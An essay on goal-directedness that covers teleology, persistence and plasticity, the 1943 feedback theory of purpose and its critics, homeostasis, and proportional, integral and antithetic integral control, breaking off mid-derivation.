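# Defining agency by goal-directedness: feedback, homeostasis, upper direction and the origin of targets

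## What goal-directed behaviour is and why it needs explaining

Goal-directed behaviour tends towards a particular state and continues to do so when something gets in the way. For example, a bacterium swims towards food, a swallow flies south for the winter, and a heating system holds a house near one temperature. The study of ends and goals is called teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end, and goes back to Plato and Aristotle. The modern debate about goal-directedness began in the 1940s, when thermostats, speed governors and homing weapons were spreading through industry and warfare. These machines behaved in some ways like animals. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, compares a falcon chasing its prey with a heat-seeking missile chasing its target, and asks what they have in common that makes it natural to ascribe a goal to both. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert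 Wiener and Julian Bigelow gave one early answer, negative feedback, in which a measured deviation from a value causes action that reduces the deviation.

Goal-directed behaviour is puzzling because we seem to explain it by what comes later. An ordinary causal explanation cites something earlier, as when we say that a window broke because a stone hit it. But a biologist may say that bees huddle together to keep warm, and the warmth comes after the huddling. In Duke University's *Teleology*, an introduction to his own work, the biologist Daniel McShea admits that there is something magical about an acorn that seems to take its guidance from the oak it will become. Few people believe that causes run backwards in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists backward causation among the reasons why talk of purpose in biology remains controversial,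 along with the suspicion that such talk brings in a special life force or attributes a mind to things that have none.

History gives some support to the suspicion. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel's remark that physicists before Newton counted even the fall of heavy bodies as goal-directed, since each body had a natural place to reach. Physicists stopped doing so once they had better mechanics. It is fair to wonder whether better explanations will one day lead us to stop counting the behaviour of the bacterium and the swallow as goal-directed too.

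Tugby points out in the book *Teleology* that an end can explain something without ever coming about, which answers the worry about backward causation. A knife is for cutting even if it never leaves the drawer, and a cut that never happens cannot cause anything. So whatever makes it true that the knife is for cutting must be, at least in part, a fact about the knife as it is now.

If the future state doesn't cause the behaviour, something in the present must, and theories disagree about what. For a person, the obvious candidate is an intention, which exists before the action. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr proposed a program, chiefly a genetic one, which exists before the process it guides. McShea proposes a larger structure that contains and directs the thing that moves.

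### Persistence and plasticity

We need a description of goal-directed behaviour that does not assume any of these answers before we can compare them. The usual description relies on two properties, persistence and plasticity. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) takes both from Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and Nagel (1979). *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a trajectory or state after a disturbance. For example, a student walking to a lecture stops to greet a friend, then continues to the lecture hall. *Plasticity* is the tendency to reach the same trajectory or state from many starting points. The student also shows plasticity if she can reach the hall from either the dining hall or her dormitory.

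Tugby gives stricter definitions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. It is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if, for disturbances within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it moving towards that outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

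In this wording, both properties hold only with respect to an outcome, so a system can be persistent with respect to one outcome and not another. Persistence also holds only within a certain range, so a falcon that a storm blows out to sea is not a counterexample. The wording requires compensating changes, whereas Lee and McShea's version requires only a return. This difference hardly matters for a falcon, but it may matter a great deal for a ball in a bowl, which certainly returns, though one can doubt whether it compensates.

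Both words have other uses, and one use of "persistence" is easily confused with the meaning here. In the mathematics of random walks, a thing is persistent if it keeps moving in the direction of its last step. A bacterium that swam steadily away from its food would be highly persistent in that sense but, as Lee and McShea note, not at all persistent in the goal-directed sense.

Most twentieth-century philosophers treated goal-directedness as something that a system either has or lacks. Lee and McShea treat it as a matter of degree and propose measures of persistence and plasticity. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards the goal rather than away from it. They correct for chance because even something moving at random moves towards the goal some of the time. They measure plasticity by how much longer the path becomes as the starting point moves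 further from the goal, and compare this increase with that of a traveller who goes straight there. Reaching the goal is not enough to show plasticity, because a random walker in one or two dimensions, with no walls or repelling forces, will eventually reach any goal.

Lee and McShea tried the measures on *Escherichia coli* bacteria moving up a gradient of a chemical that attracts them and on a person following a heat gradient. The two properties were partly independent, which suggests that "goal-directed" may refer to more than one thing. The measures do not settle which systems have goals. Lee and McShea apply them only to systems that people already agree to call goal-directed, and they decline to name a score above which a system qualifies.

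Failure causes trouble for any definition of this kind. Suppose that a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. What the cat actually does fits both the hypothesis that it is after a mouse and the hypothesis that it is after a bird. Tugby, who takes the case from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, considers the natural fix of defining the goal by what the cat *would* do. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it and gone round obstacles to get it. He argues that the most obvious ways of making this precise either face counterexamples or become empty. But it is hard to avoid some appeal to what a system would do, since a torpedo that misses its ship was still directed at the ship.

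In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) reconstructs Nagel's reason for defining goals by behaviour. We cannot see the program that controls an organism, yet we judge reliably whether the organism is pursuing something, so our judgement must rest on its behaviour. Okasha replies that this confuses how we tell that a process is goal-directed with what makes it so. The reply seems right, since people identify gold by its colour even though the colour is not what makes it gold. Persistence and plasticity describe well what needs explaining, but it is disputed whether they are enough for *having* a goal.

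### The parts of a control loop

A room thermostat shows how a device with no foresight can behave in this way. The *regulated variable* is the quantity to keep steady, here the air temperature. A *sensor* measures it. In older thermostats the sensor is a bimetallic strip, which bends as the room warms or cools because its two bonded metals expand by different amounts. The *set point* is the value, say 20°C, that the device compares with its measurement. The resident chooses it by turning a dial. The *comparator* registers the difference between the measurement and the set point. The *effector*, here a boiler, heats the air.

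One piece of metal can play more than one of these roles. In a simple wall unit, the strip and an electrical contact together compare the room's temperature with the setting. The dial moves the contact, and the strip touches it whenever the room is colder than the setting.

Now someone opens a window in January. The air cools to 18°C, the strip bends until it meets the contact, current flows and the boiler fires. The room warms. At 20°C or slightly above, the strip bends away, which stops the current and the boiler. With the window still open, the air cools and the cycle repeats. This is a feedback loop because the boiler changes the temperature that the strip responds to, and the feedback is negative because the change reduces the gap between the room's temperature and 20°C. The future temperature of 20°C has no effect at any stage, because the strip's present temperature and the contact's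 present position determine whether the boiler runs.

The behaviour is persistent, since the temperature recovers after the window opens, and plastic, since the temperature reaches 20°C whether the house starts at 5°C or 15°C. Both properties have limits because the system can only heat. If the room reaches 28°C on a hot day, all it can do is leave the boiler off. Although nothing here moves through space, Lee and McShea count a heating and cooling system of this sort as making the temperature of a house goal-directed, with the "movement" taking place along a scale of temperatures.

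The feedback loop is one way to produce persistence and plasticity. Neither definition mentions a sensor or a set point, so a system could show both properties without those parts.

### Mechanism, origin and ownership

A person who asks why a system pursues its target may want to know how it keeps to the target, why it has the mechanism at all, or what makes the target the system's own. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. A thermostat's feedback loop explains how it keeps to its target, and an engineer's design explains why it has the loop. One reason to doubt that the target is the thermostat's own is that the resident picked 20°C and could pick 17°C tomorrow.

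Natural selection explains why organisms have structures that serve ends, and Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, makes it the ultimate source of explanation in biology. But selection does not act on a bacterium during the few seconds it swims, so it cannot fully explain goal-directed behaviour. McShea therefore asks, in Duke University's *Teleology*, for a theory of mechanism as well as a theory of origins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biologist Jacques Monod had already taken a similar approach, explaining goal-directed activity by feedback mechanisms and the presence of those mechanisms by natural selection.

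Philosophers disagree about how far a system's history bears on its goal. Many philosophers of biology hold that a heart has the goal of beating because beating is why past hearts were copied. The tradition from Rosenblueth and his colleagues to Nagel instead locates the goal in the system's present organisation. Tugby explains that, on this view, a device that came together by accident could still be goal-directed, and a designer's intention does not fix a device's goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener gave the example of a weapon that is organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's wishes.

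Of the three questions, ownership is the hardest to state without assuming an answer. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau observes that a steam engine's governor benefits the people who use the engine, whereas a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker. Two systems could differ in who benefits even if their control loops were alike. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for the source of an organism's norms, the standards by which its behaviour can go wrong, in how the organism maintains itself rather than in its ancestors' history. Others reserve the word *agency* for systems that are the source of their own goal-directed behaviour, but disagree about what this requires.

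### Goals, functions and teleonomy

A goal belongs to a whole system or to its behaviour, while a function belongs to a part or activity that contributes to something larger. The human body's temperature-control system has the goal of keeping the core near 37°C, and shivering has the function of helping it do so. Okasha remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

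The goal of a behaviour can differ from its function. Some freshwater plankton change their depth over the day in response to the light. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can check with lamps. On the standard account, the behaviour's function is the advantage for which selection favoured it. On Okasha's reading, that advantage is more likely something that correlates with the light level, such as safety from predators.

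*Teleology* covers every appeal to ends, including the divine craftsman of Plato's *Timaeus* and the idea that evolution itself follows a plan. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the term *teleonomy* in 1958 to describe the goal-directedness of organisms and their activities alone, without implying that ends act as causes. Later biologists used the term in different ways, and Mayr tied it to his idea of a program.

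### Six test cases

A definition of goal-directed behaviour has to give some verdict on each of the following, and defend it.

- **A ball in a bowl** rolls back to the bottom from wherever on the side one lets it go.
- **A thermostat** brings a room back to the temperature on its dial.
- **A homing torpedo** steers by the sound of a ship, and turns back towards the ship after a passing pod of whales has drawn it off course.
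- **A bacterium in a food gradient** makes its way towards the food although small currents keep knocking it aside.
- **A dung beetle leaving a dung pile** carries off its ball of dung in a straight line, over stones and through grass, before other beetles can steal it.
- **A person running an errand** sets out to post a letter, stops for a phone call, drives round a closed road and arrives at the post office.

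Nobody doubts that the person has a goal, but opinion is most divided about the ball. Bedau thinks such a system is clearly not really goal-directed, and Nagel feared that a definition broad enough to include it would include nearly every process in nature. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, call even a rock falling down a well minimally goal-directed, and they look for some other difference between the rock and the bacterium.

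## Purpose defined as control by negative feedback

Engineers used negative feedback long before it became the basis of a theory of purpose. Cziko, in *The Engineering of Purpose*, traces it to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. His water clock needed a steady flow, so he kept the water in one vessel at a constant level with a float and valve, much like those in a modern toilet cistern. When the water dropped, the float dropped and opened the valve, and the incoming water lifted the float until the valve shut. James Watt's governor of 1788 kept a steam engine at a steady speed with two spinning weights, which swung outwards as the engine sped up and reduced its steam. Engineers valued such devices for the labour they saved, and few people saw in them an account of what it is to have a purpose. But the philosopher R. B. Perry reviewed such an account in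 1917, using the thermostat and the governor among his examples.

The version that became famous grew out of anti-aircraft work in the Second World War. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, recounts how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict this position from tracking data. Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, describes the device as an assembly of vacuum tubes, resistors and condensers meant to replicate the intentions of a hidden enemy pilot. The project did not succeed, but according to Pickering it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between how things are and how they should be, in this case between the target and the exploding shells. The third member of the group, the physiologist Arturo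 Rosenblueth, had worked at Harvard with Walter Cannon on how bodies regulate themselves.

### The classification of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) begin by proposing to study an object through its outputs, which are the changes it produces in its surroundings, and its inputs, which are the outside events that modify it. Their behaviouristic method deliberately leaves out the object's structure and internal organisation. They define *behaviour* as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Nearly everything behaves in this sense, so the rest of the essay narrows the term by a series of divisions.

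They first separate active from passive behaviour. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, even if it took in that energy earlier and stored it. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which controls the energy of the moving air but does not supply it.

Rosenblueth and his colleagues call active behaviour *purposeful* if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, and random if not. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they defend the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose, and the movement follows automatically, without his ordering certain muscles to contract in a certain sequence. They suggest that physiologists had learned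 so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the motor regions of the brain because this sets off the output pathways without setting off a purpose. The conjecture is reasonable, but the appeal to voluntary action is odd in a behaviourist essay, since a person's awareness of choosing to drink is neither an input nor an output.

Only some machines are purposeful in this sense. A roulette wheel turns at random by design. A clock has a use, but its movement does not tend towards a final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but one can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it works. Reaching a goal is intrinsic to how a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism works. Engineers had coined the word *servomechanism* for machines of this kind.

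Purposeful behaviour divides again by whether it uses feedback. Engineers use "feedback" broadly for any arrangement that returns some of a machine's output to it as input. Rosenblueth and his colleagues use the word more narrowly for control by the margin of error, which is how far the object is from its goal at a given time. For example, a torpedo that detects the sound of a ship to its left turns left. As the turn brings the ship nearer to dead ahead, the error shrinks and the torpedo straightens out.

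Finally, they divide feedback-controlled behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which they call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee both the target's path and the stone's, and shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. What an animal can predict depends partly on its senses. A bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing because smell gives it only spatial information. Prediction also depends on the nervous system. They guess, without presenting experiments, that rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, whereas humans may be capable of quite high orders.

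The definition gives the expected result in most of the test cases. The heating system, the torpedo, the bacterium and the person running an errand all plausibly count as purposeful and feedback-controlled, though only the person clearly predicts anything. A ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl is excluded at the start because it is passive. The dung beetle is harder to classify, because it is not moving toward any object or event, and a straight path away from a dung pile seems to have no more of a final condition than the movement of a clock. We can solve this by treating the beetle's goal as a heading, which it recovers after each stone diverts it, but then the definition has to cover keeping to a course as well as arriving somewhere.

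Rosenblueth and his colleagues accepted that behaviour could be divided in other ways, and that each of their divisions picks out one interesting feature somewhat arbitrarily and leaves a shapeless remainder. They wanted a single analysis for both machines and organisms. They found that the two share the same broad classes of behaviour and that the deep differences are internal, with organisms made mostly of large protein molecules and machines mostly of metal.

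### Does purpose require feedback?

Rosenblueth and his colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because signals from the goal are necessary at some time to direct it. This claim is stronger than their classification, which includes purposeful behaviour without feedback. For example, a snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve impulses probably could not travel from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles in time to alter the strike. A person can also set a machine to run into a lamp even though the machine cannot detect light.

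These statements are hard to reconcile. The snake arguably does receive a signal "at some time", because it sees the frog before it strikes, but that signal only starts the movement and does not correct any error in it. The machine that cannot detect light receives no signal at all. The essay's last pages offer a better position, applying *teleological* only to purposeful behaviour that is controlled by the error. Negative feedback then defines teleological behaviour and purpose remains the wider notion, so the snake's strike can be purposeful without being teleological.

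This narrower claim is a clear answer to the old worry about backward causation. Rosenblueth and his colleagues thought that teleology had been discredited because people took it to require a cause later than its effect, and that scientists had rejected purpose along with the later cause. An error signal doesn't require a later cause. Only present states act in the torpedo and the thermostat, so teleological behaviour can be fully deterministic.

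The definition also explains one way purposeful behaviour can fail. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot badly when the light changes direction. The larger error causes a stronger turn back, the machine overshoots further on the other side, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. The corrections now add to the error, so feedback meant to be negative has become positive at that frequency of swing. Rosenblueth and his colleagues compare this with a patient who has a disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. At rest the patient shows no obvious disorder. When he is asked to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. They tentatively suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

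The resemblance between the machine and the patient suggests that the same fault causes both failures, but cannot establish it. For the definition of purpose, it matters more that neither reaches its target. Tugby cites the overshooting machine as a problem for any account that identifies goals by watching systems succeed, since the machine may miss every time and never recover. If we know that the machine contains a loop that responds to its distance from the light, we can say that the light was its target all along. But this requires knowing how the machine works, which the behaviouristic method was supposed to leave out.

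### Taylor's objections and the car that follows a man

The philosopher Richard Taylor published a detailed criticism in the same journal seven years later, after Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had made the ideas fashionable. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Taylor quotes Wiener's recollection from the book that the original essay could only state a programme for a large body of experiments. Taylor evidently thought that the programme needed firmer foundations.

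Many of his points concern how broad the definitions are. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a still object is behaving whenever other things move around it. The essay never defines "correlation", and in ordinary speech two things are correlated if they are related to each other in some way. Suppose a child lights a firework rocket, which goes astray and lands on a barn. The rocket supplied its own energy and ended in a definite spatial relation to the barn, so the wording allows us to interpret the barn as its goal.

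In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some exasperation that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the essay. But they gave way on one important example. According to von Glasersfeld's review of the dispute, *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), Taylor raised the case of a compass needle, which swings back to north after a push. Rosenblueth and Wiener classed the needle's behaviour as passive but agreed that it seemed desirable to call its return purposeful, with the resting position as its goal.

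This concession weakened the 1943 position, which had classed purposeful behaviour as a kind of active behaviour, so that a passive thing could not have a purpose. If the needle has one, it is hard to see why a weathervane should not. Von Glasersfeld thinks the example misled both sides. The outside magnetic field wholly determines where the needle comes to rest, just as the wind determines the direction of a vane. In a feedback mechanism, the response to a signal depends on how the signal compares with a reference value inside the mechanism. When a room is at 18°C, a thermostat turns the boiler on if it is set to 20°C and leaves it off if it is set to 17°C. Taylor had described negative feedback as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose that behaviour, which leaves out the reference value. I find this diagnosis persuasive for the thermostat,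 but the defence depends on what is inside the device.

Taylor also objected that the definition leaves out what "purpose" means. He doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He held that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about, though neither has to be conscious. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it.

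Rosenblueth and Wiener's best-known reply, which Cziko quotes, is the example of a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. In either case, the car swerves left when the man dodges left. We judge from the car's movement that it is after him, before we see who or what is driving. They imply that the purpose we ascribe to the car therefore cannot depend on a driver's desire.

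The example shows that we can recognise pursuit without knowing what produces it. It is weaker evidence that the two cars have a purpose in the same sense. Suppose the driver has mistaken a stranger for his enemy. He brakes when he sees the stranger's face, because he wanted to kill only his enemy. A machine that homes in on the nearest pedestrian would keep going. A defender of the 1943 view can fairly answer that braking is behaviour too, and that a more elaborate machine could check faces. But this changes the claim, because observing the short chase is no longer enough to identify the car's purpose. We also need to know how the car would behave in many situations that never arise.

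### Missing goals and multiple goals

Israel Scheffler made two objections to the feedback definition in 1959. One is that people purposefully look for things that do not exist. These searches would not count as purposeful under the definition, because it requires signals from the goal to direct the behaviour, and something that does not exist cannot send signals.

If the council demolished the post office last week and the person with a letter to post doesn't know, she still sets out, drives round the closed road and turns into the right street. She persists just as she would if the post office were still there, though no signal from it guides her. Signals from road signs and familiar buildings do guide her, but only because she takes them to show the way to the post office, and the definition doesn't mention what she takes them to show.

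One might reply that a goal is a state of affairs, not an object. The thermostat requires this change anyway, because a temperature of 20°C that the room has not yet reached cannot send signals. The 1943 essay alternates between the two ideas, referring in one place to signals from the goal and in another to the difference between the object's present state and the final state. The second wording suits the thermostat much better, but it raises the question of how a difference from a state that does not exist can affect anything now. In the thermostat, the position of the electrical contact stands in for 20°C. In the errand, it is natural to say that the driver's idea of the post office plays this part.

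Scheffler's other objection is that the same behaviour, and the same feedback loop, fits several descriptions of its goal. A thermostat appears to keep the air in a room at 20°C. It also keeps its metal strip at 20°C and prevents the strip from resting against the contact for long. In normal conditions all three occur together, so we cannot tell by watching the thermostat which one is its goal.

If we put a warm lamp under the thermostat, the strip stays bent away from the contact while the room grows cold. The loop therefore regulates the temperature of the strip, and regulates the temperature of the room only as long as the two agree. But if the goal is whatever the loop actually regulates, then the thermostat above the lamp is working correctly, and we can't say that it has failed to heat the room. Bedau makes a similar point about defective systems, which would count as directed to the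 wrong goal because their behaviour is persistent and plastic with respect to the wrong state. Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Douglas Ehring in which a bird of prey systematically misses its mark and wounds its victims instead of killing them, so that wounding would count as its goal if we judged by what it reliably brings about.

Asking what the system would do in other circumstances narrows down its possible goals but does not settle which one it has. Scheffler observed that if someone put down a bowl of cream, a cat crouching at a mousehole would go after it as readily as it would go after a mouse, but it does not follow that the cat is crouching there for cream.

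### Feedback cannot be read off from inputs and outputs

These objections assume that we can at least tell when a system uses negative feedback. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, pointed out that both the critics and the defenders of the 1943 essay had accepted the concept on more or less intuitive grounds. Wiener himself had become more cautious about the simplest cases, remarking in the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* that the simple linear feedbacks that had first drawn scientists to the subject now looked far less simple.

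A serious problem for the behaviouristic method is that a record of inputs and outputs need not reveal whether there is any feedback inside. An amplifier shows this clearly. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, worked out how to use negative feedback in amplifiers for undersea telephone cables. He built in far more amplification than he needed and used feedback to throw most of it away. Call the raw amplification *A*, the incoming signal *x* and the outgoing signal *y*, and let the circuit subtract a fraction *b* of the output from the input. Then

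*y* = *A*(*x* − *by*), which gives *y* = *Ax* / (1 + *Ab*).

If *A* is 100,000 and *b* is 0.01, the output is about 99.9 times the input. Suppose a second amplifier has no feedback loop and just multiplies its input by 99.9. Someone who can see only the input and output signals cannot tell the two amplifiers apart.

The loop makes a difference when the parts age. If the vacuum tubes lose half their raw amplification, Black's kind of amplifier still multiplies by about 99.8, whereas the plain one drops to about 50. This stability was the point of the invention, since the tubes had to work on the ocean floor for perhaps twenty years. But an observer who sees only steady output over many years cannot infer a loop, because a plain amplifier with tubes that never aged would give the same record. He would have to look inside to find out what happened to the tubes.

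The argument is weaker against the torpedo, because its feedback loop passes through the sea, where we can observe it. We can see that the direction of the sound affects the rudder and that the rudder affects the direction of the sound, and we can test this by moving the ship. But we still do not observe any comparison with a goal. A torpedo that computes the difference between its present bearing and a stored bearing of zero makes the same turns as one in which sound on the left pushes the rudder left, so we would have to examine how a torpedo is built to know whether anything in it represents being on course.

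It is therefore unclear whether the 1943 definition was ever behaviourist. Bedau groups it with accounts that characterise goal-directed systems by their internal causal structure, which seems right about the definition, if not necessarily about the method Rosenblueth and his colleagues announced. They identified purpose from objects' observable behaviour but defined its most important kind by a mechanism, negative feedback.

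### Putting the goal inside the loop

A natural repair is to accept this and require the system to represent its goal internally. Behaviour is then goal-directed if the system compares what it senses with this representation and acts to reduce the difference. Tugby attributes versions of the idea to Frederick Adams (1979) and Roger Faber (1986). Von Glasersfeld finds it in the work of William Powers, author of *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). On Powers's view, a feedback system acts to keep what it senses in line with a reference, so the goal is neither outside the system nor in the future.

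The repair handles missing goals well, because the driver can represent a post office that no longer exists, and the representation can guide her as effectively as before. It also handles failure, because a system can represent a goal it never reaches. And it excludes the compass needle, which contains nothing that represents north and could have represented south-east instead.

Appealing to representation helps less with the problem of multiple goals, because it moves the ambiguity from the behaviour to the representation. If the cat represents a mouse and not a bowl of cream, we know what it is waiting for, but we now need to know what makes its inner state a representation of a mouse. The position of the thermostat's contact could likewise represent 20°C in the air of the room or 20°C in the strip, and the lamp experiment cannot settle which, since the contact is in the same position either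 way. One could appeal to the resident, who turned the dial to warm the room, but that explains the thermostat's goal by a person's intention, and intentions are among the things a reductive theory of purpose was meant to explain.

Tugby's main objection is that simple goal-directed systems do not seem to have representations in any literal sense. How serious this is depends on what counts as a representation. If any physical setting that a loop uses for comparison counts, the thermostat has one. It's less obvious that a torpedo has one if sound merely pushes its rudder, or that a bacterium has one of the food it swims towards. If a representation must be more like an idea, which can be mistaken about the world, the driver has one and the thermostat probably does not. The weaker definition risks making the requirement trivial, while the stronger one gives up the single account of machines,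 animals and people that made the 1943 essay exciting.

Either way, we have to abandon the behaviourist programme's central rule, that we can establish an object's goal by examining its inputs and outputs and ignoring its structure. Two objects could behave alike even though only one contains the representation. Behaviour is still evidence of goals, and often very good evidence, but the goal is now a fact about the system's internal structure, which is where Rosenblueth and his colleagues had placed the differences between organisms and machines.

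In the repaired version, negative feedback explains how a system corrects its errors relative to a target. It explains why the torpedo turns back towards the ship and why the room recovers after someone opens a window, and it gives a plausible model of why the patient's hand shakes. It does not explain why the system has that target. An error signal is a difference from some value, and the loop works the same way whatever that value is. As von Glasersfeld says, the user always sets a machine's target. He argues that an organism needs something further, because a toddler who learns to avoid a hot stove must already prefer not to feel pain, or there would be no mistake to correct. In the same book, *The Things We Do*, Cziko likewise finds that the early work on feedback left it unclear how systems represent their purposes and where those purposes come from.

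## Homeostasis and what a set point is

A thermostat works as well at 17°C as at 20°C, but a body dies if some of the values it regulates stray too far. In the nineteenth century the French physiologist Claude Bernard argued that the cells of a complex animal live in its blood and other fluids, not in the outside world. The animal can move between hot and cold places because it keeps this internal environment nearly constant. In the 1920s Walter Cannon, a Harvard physiologist who worked with Rosenblueth, named this constancy *homeostasis*. He used a Greek word for "similar" rather than the word for "same" because the conditions vary a little.

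*The Engineering of Purpose* recounts that Cannon attributed the stability of the internal environment to the involuntary part of the nervous system. It steadies blood pressure by changing the heart rate and the width of the blood vessels, and blood oxygen by changing the breathing rate. Cannon had little interest in voluntary movement, but Wiener later proposed that it controls an animal's external environment in much the same way.

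The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who also built an adaptive machine called the homeostat, gave the idea an exact form in the middle of the twentieth century. He called a variable *essential* if it must stay within limits for the organism to survive. A system is homeostatic if it keeps its essential variables within those limits despite outside disturbances. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the condition as

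*x*(*t*) ∈ Ω for all *t* ≥ 0,

where *x*(*t*) is the state of the system at time *t* and Ω is the region of states in which it remains viable.

This partly answers von Glasersfeld's question about where an organism's targets come from, because the limits of Ω depend on what kills the organism and nobody has to choose them. But the definition contains no set point. A body meets the condition whether it holds its temperature at exactly 37°C or lets it drift between 36°C and 38°C. The limits do not explain why the body keeps to 37°C, which is much closer to the highest core temperature people survive than to the lowest.

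### Proportional and integral control

A small calculation shows what a set point does. Suppose that a room at temperature *T* loses heat at the rate *a*(*T* − *T*ₒᵤₜ), where *T*ₒᵤₜ is the temperature outside and *a* measures how badly the walls insulate. The thermostat described earlier switches a boiler fully on or off. Replace it with a heater whose output rises smoothly with the error, so that it supplies heat at the rate *K*(*r* − *T*), where *r* is the set point and *K* is the strength of the response. Engineers call this *proportional control*. The temperature comes to rest when the heater supplies as much as the room loses:

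*a*(*T* − *T*ₒᵤₜ) = *K*(*r* − *T*), which gives *T* = (*aT*ₒᵤₜ + *Kr*) / (*a* + *K*).

Let *a* be 1, *K* be 9 and *r* be 20°C. The room settles at 180/10, or 18°C, when it is 0°C outside, and at 190/10, or 19°C, when it is 10°C outside. It never reaches 20°C in cold weather because at 20°C the heater would supply nothing while the room went on losing heat. At 18°C, the two-degree error produces 18 units of heat, which equals what the room loses. A stronger heater shrinks the error but cannot remove it. With *K* at 99, the room settles at 19.8°C when it is 0°C outside.

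The controller compares the room's temperature with a set point of 20°C every day, but even when it is working properly, the room settles at 18°C on a freezing day and 19°C on a mild one. On the freezing day, the room returns to 18°C after someone opens a window for a minute or lets in warm air from the kitchen. If we judged by persistence and plasticity alone, we would take these resting temperatures to be the targets.

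To remove the error, an engineer can let it determine how fast the heater's output changes, instead of how large the output is. If *u* is the heat supplied and *c* is a positive constant, then

d*u*/d*t* = *c*(*r* − *T*).

This is *integral control*, named for the fact that the output now depends on the sum of all past errors. The output grows while the room is below 20°C and shrinks while it is above. It can stay constant only if *T* = *r*, so 20°C is the only temperature at which the room can settle. The heater eventually supplies 20 units when it is 0°C outside and 10 units when it is 10°C outside, without any input about the outdoor temperature or the quality of the walls.

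The table adds a heater that gives out a constant 20 units and has no controller at all.

| Heater | Room when it is 0°C outside | Room when it is 10°C outside |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 20°C | 30°C |
| Proportional control | 18°C | 19°C |
| Integral control | 20°C | 20°C |

If the temperature outside rises by ten degrees, the room warms by ten degrees with constant heat, by one degree with proportional control, and not at all with integral control. On a freezing day, the uncontrolled heater does better than the proportional one. Control protects the room from changes in the temperature outside, and detecting that protection takes more than a single temperature reading.

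Integral control has limits too. If the temperature outside keeps falling at a steady rate, the heater's output has to keep rising, and integral control can only keep raising it if there is a lasting error. Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2014), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, note that integral control by itself cannot stabilise a system that moves away from equilibrium when left alone, though a mixture of proportional and integral control can. Despite these limits, most automatic controllers in industry include an integral part.

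### Where the target physically is

In a thermostat the target is the position of an electrical contact. In a cistern it is the position of the float on the link that joins it to the valve, which determines the level at which the water stops. A person can point to either part and adjust it. It is less obvious what could set a target in a cell, where the parts are molecules drifting about and colliding.

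Briat and colleagues designed an integral controller that uses only four chemical reactions. To regulate the number of molecules of some kind, *X*, the controller adds two other kinds, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂.

- *Reference:* the cell makes *Z*₁ at a constant rate μ.
- *Measurement:* the cell makes *Z*₂ at the rate θ*X*, so more *X* means more *Z*₂.
- *Comparison:* one *Z*₁ and one *Z*₂ meet and destroy each other, at a rate governed by a constant η.
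- *Actuation:* *Z*₁ promotes the production of *X*, directly or through other molecules.

If there is too little *X*, the cell makes too little *Z*₂ to destroy all the *Z*₁. The surplus *Z*₁ then drives up the production of *X*. Briat and colleagues called the design *antithetic* because the two controller molecules annihilate each other. Using angle brackets for averages, the numbers of the two molecules change as follows:

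d⟨*Z*₁⟩/d*t* = μ − η⟨*Z*₁*Z*₂⟩

d⟨*Z*₂⟩/d*t* = θ⟨*X*⟩ − η⟨*Z*₁*Z*₂⟩

The term for mutual destruction is the same in both lines, because each encounter removes one molecule of each kind. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore eliminates it:

d⟨*Z*₁ − *Z*₂⟩/d*t* = μ − θ⟨*X*⟩ = θ(μ/θ − ⟨*X*⟩).

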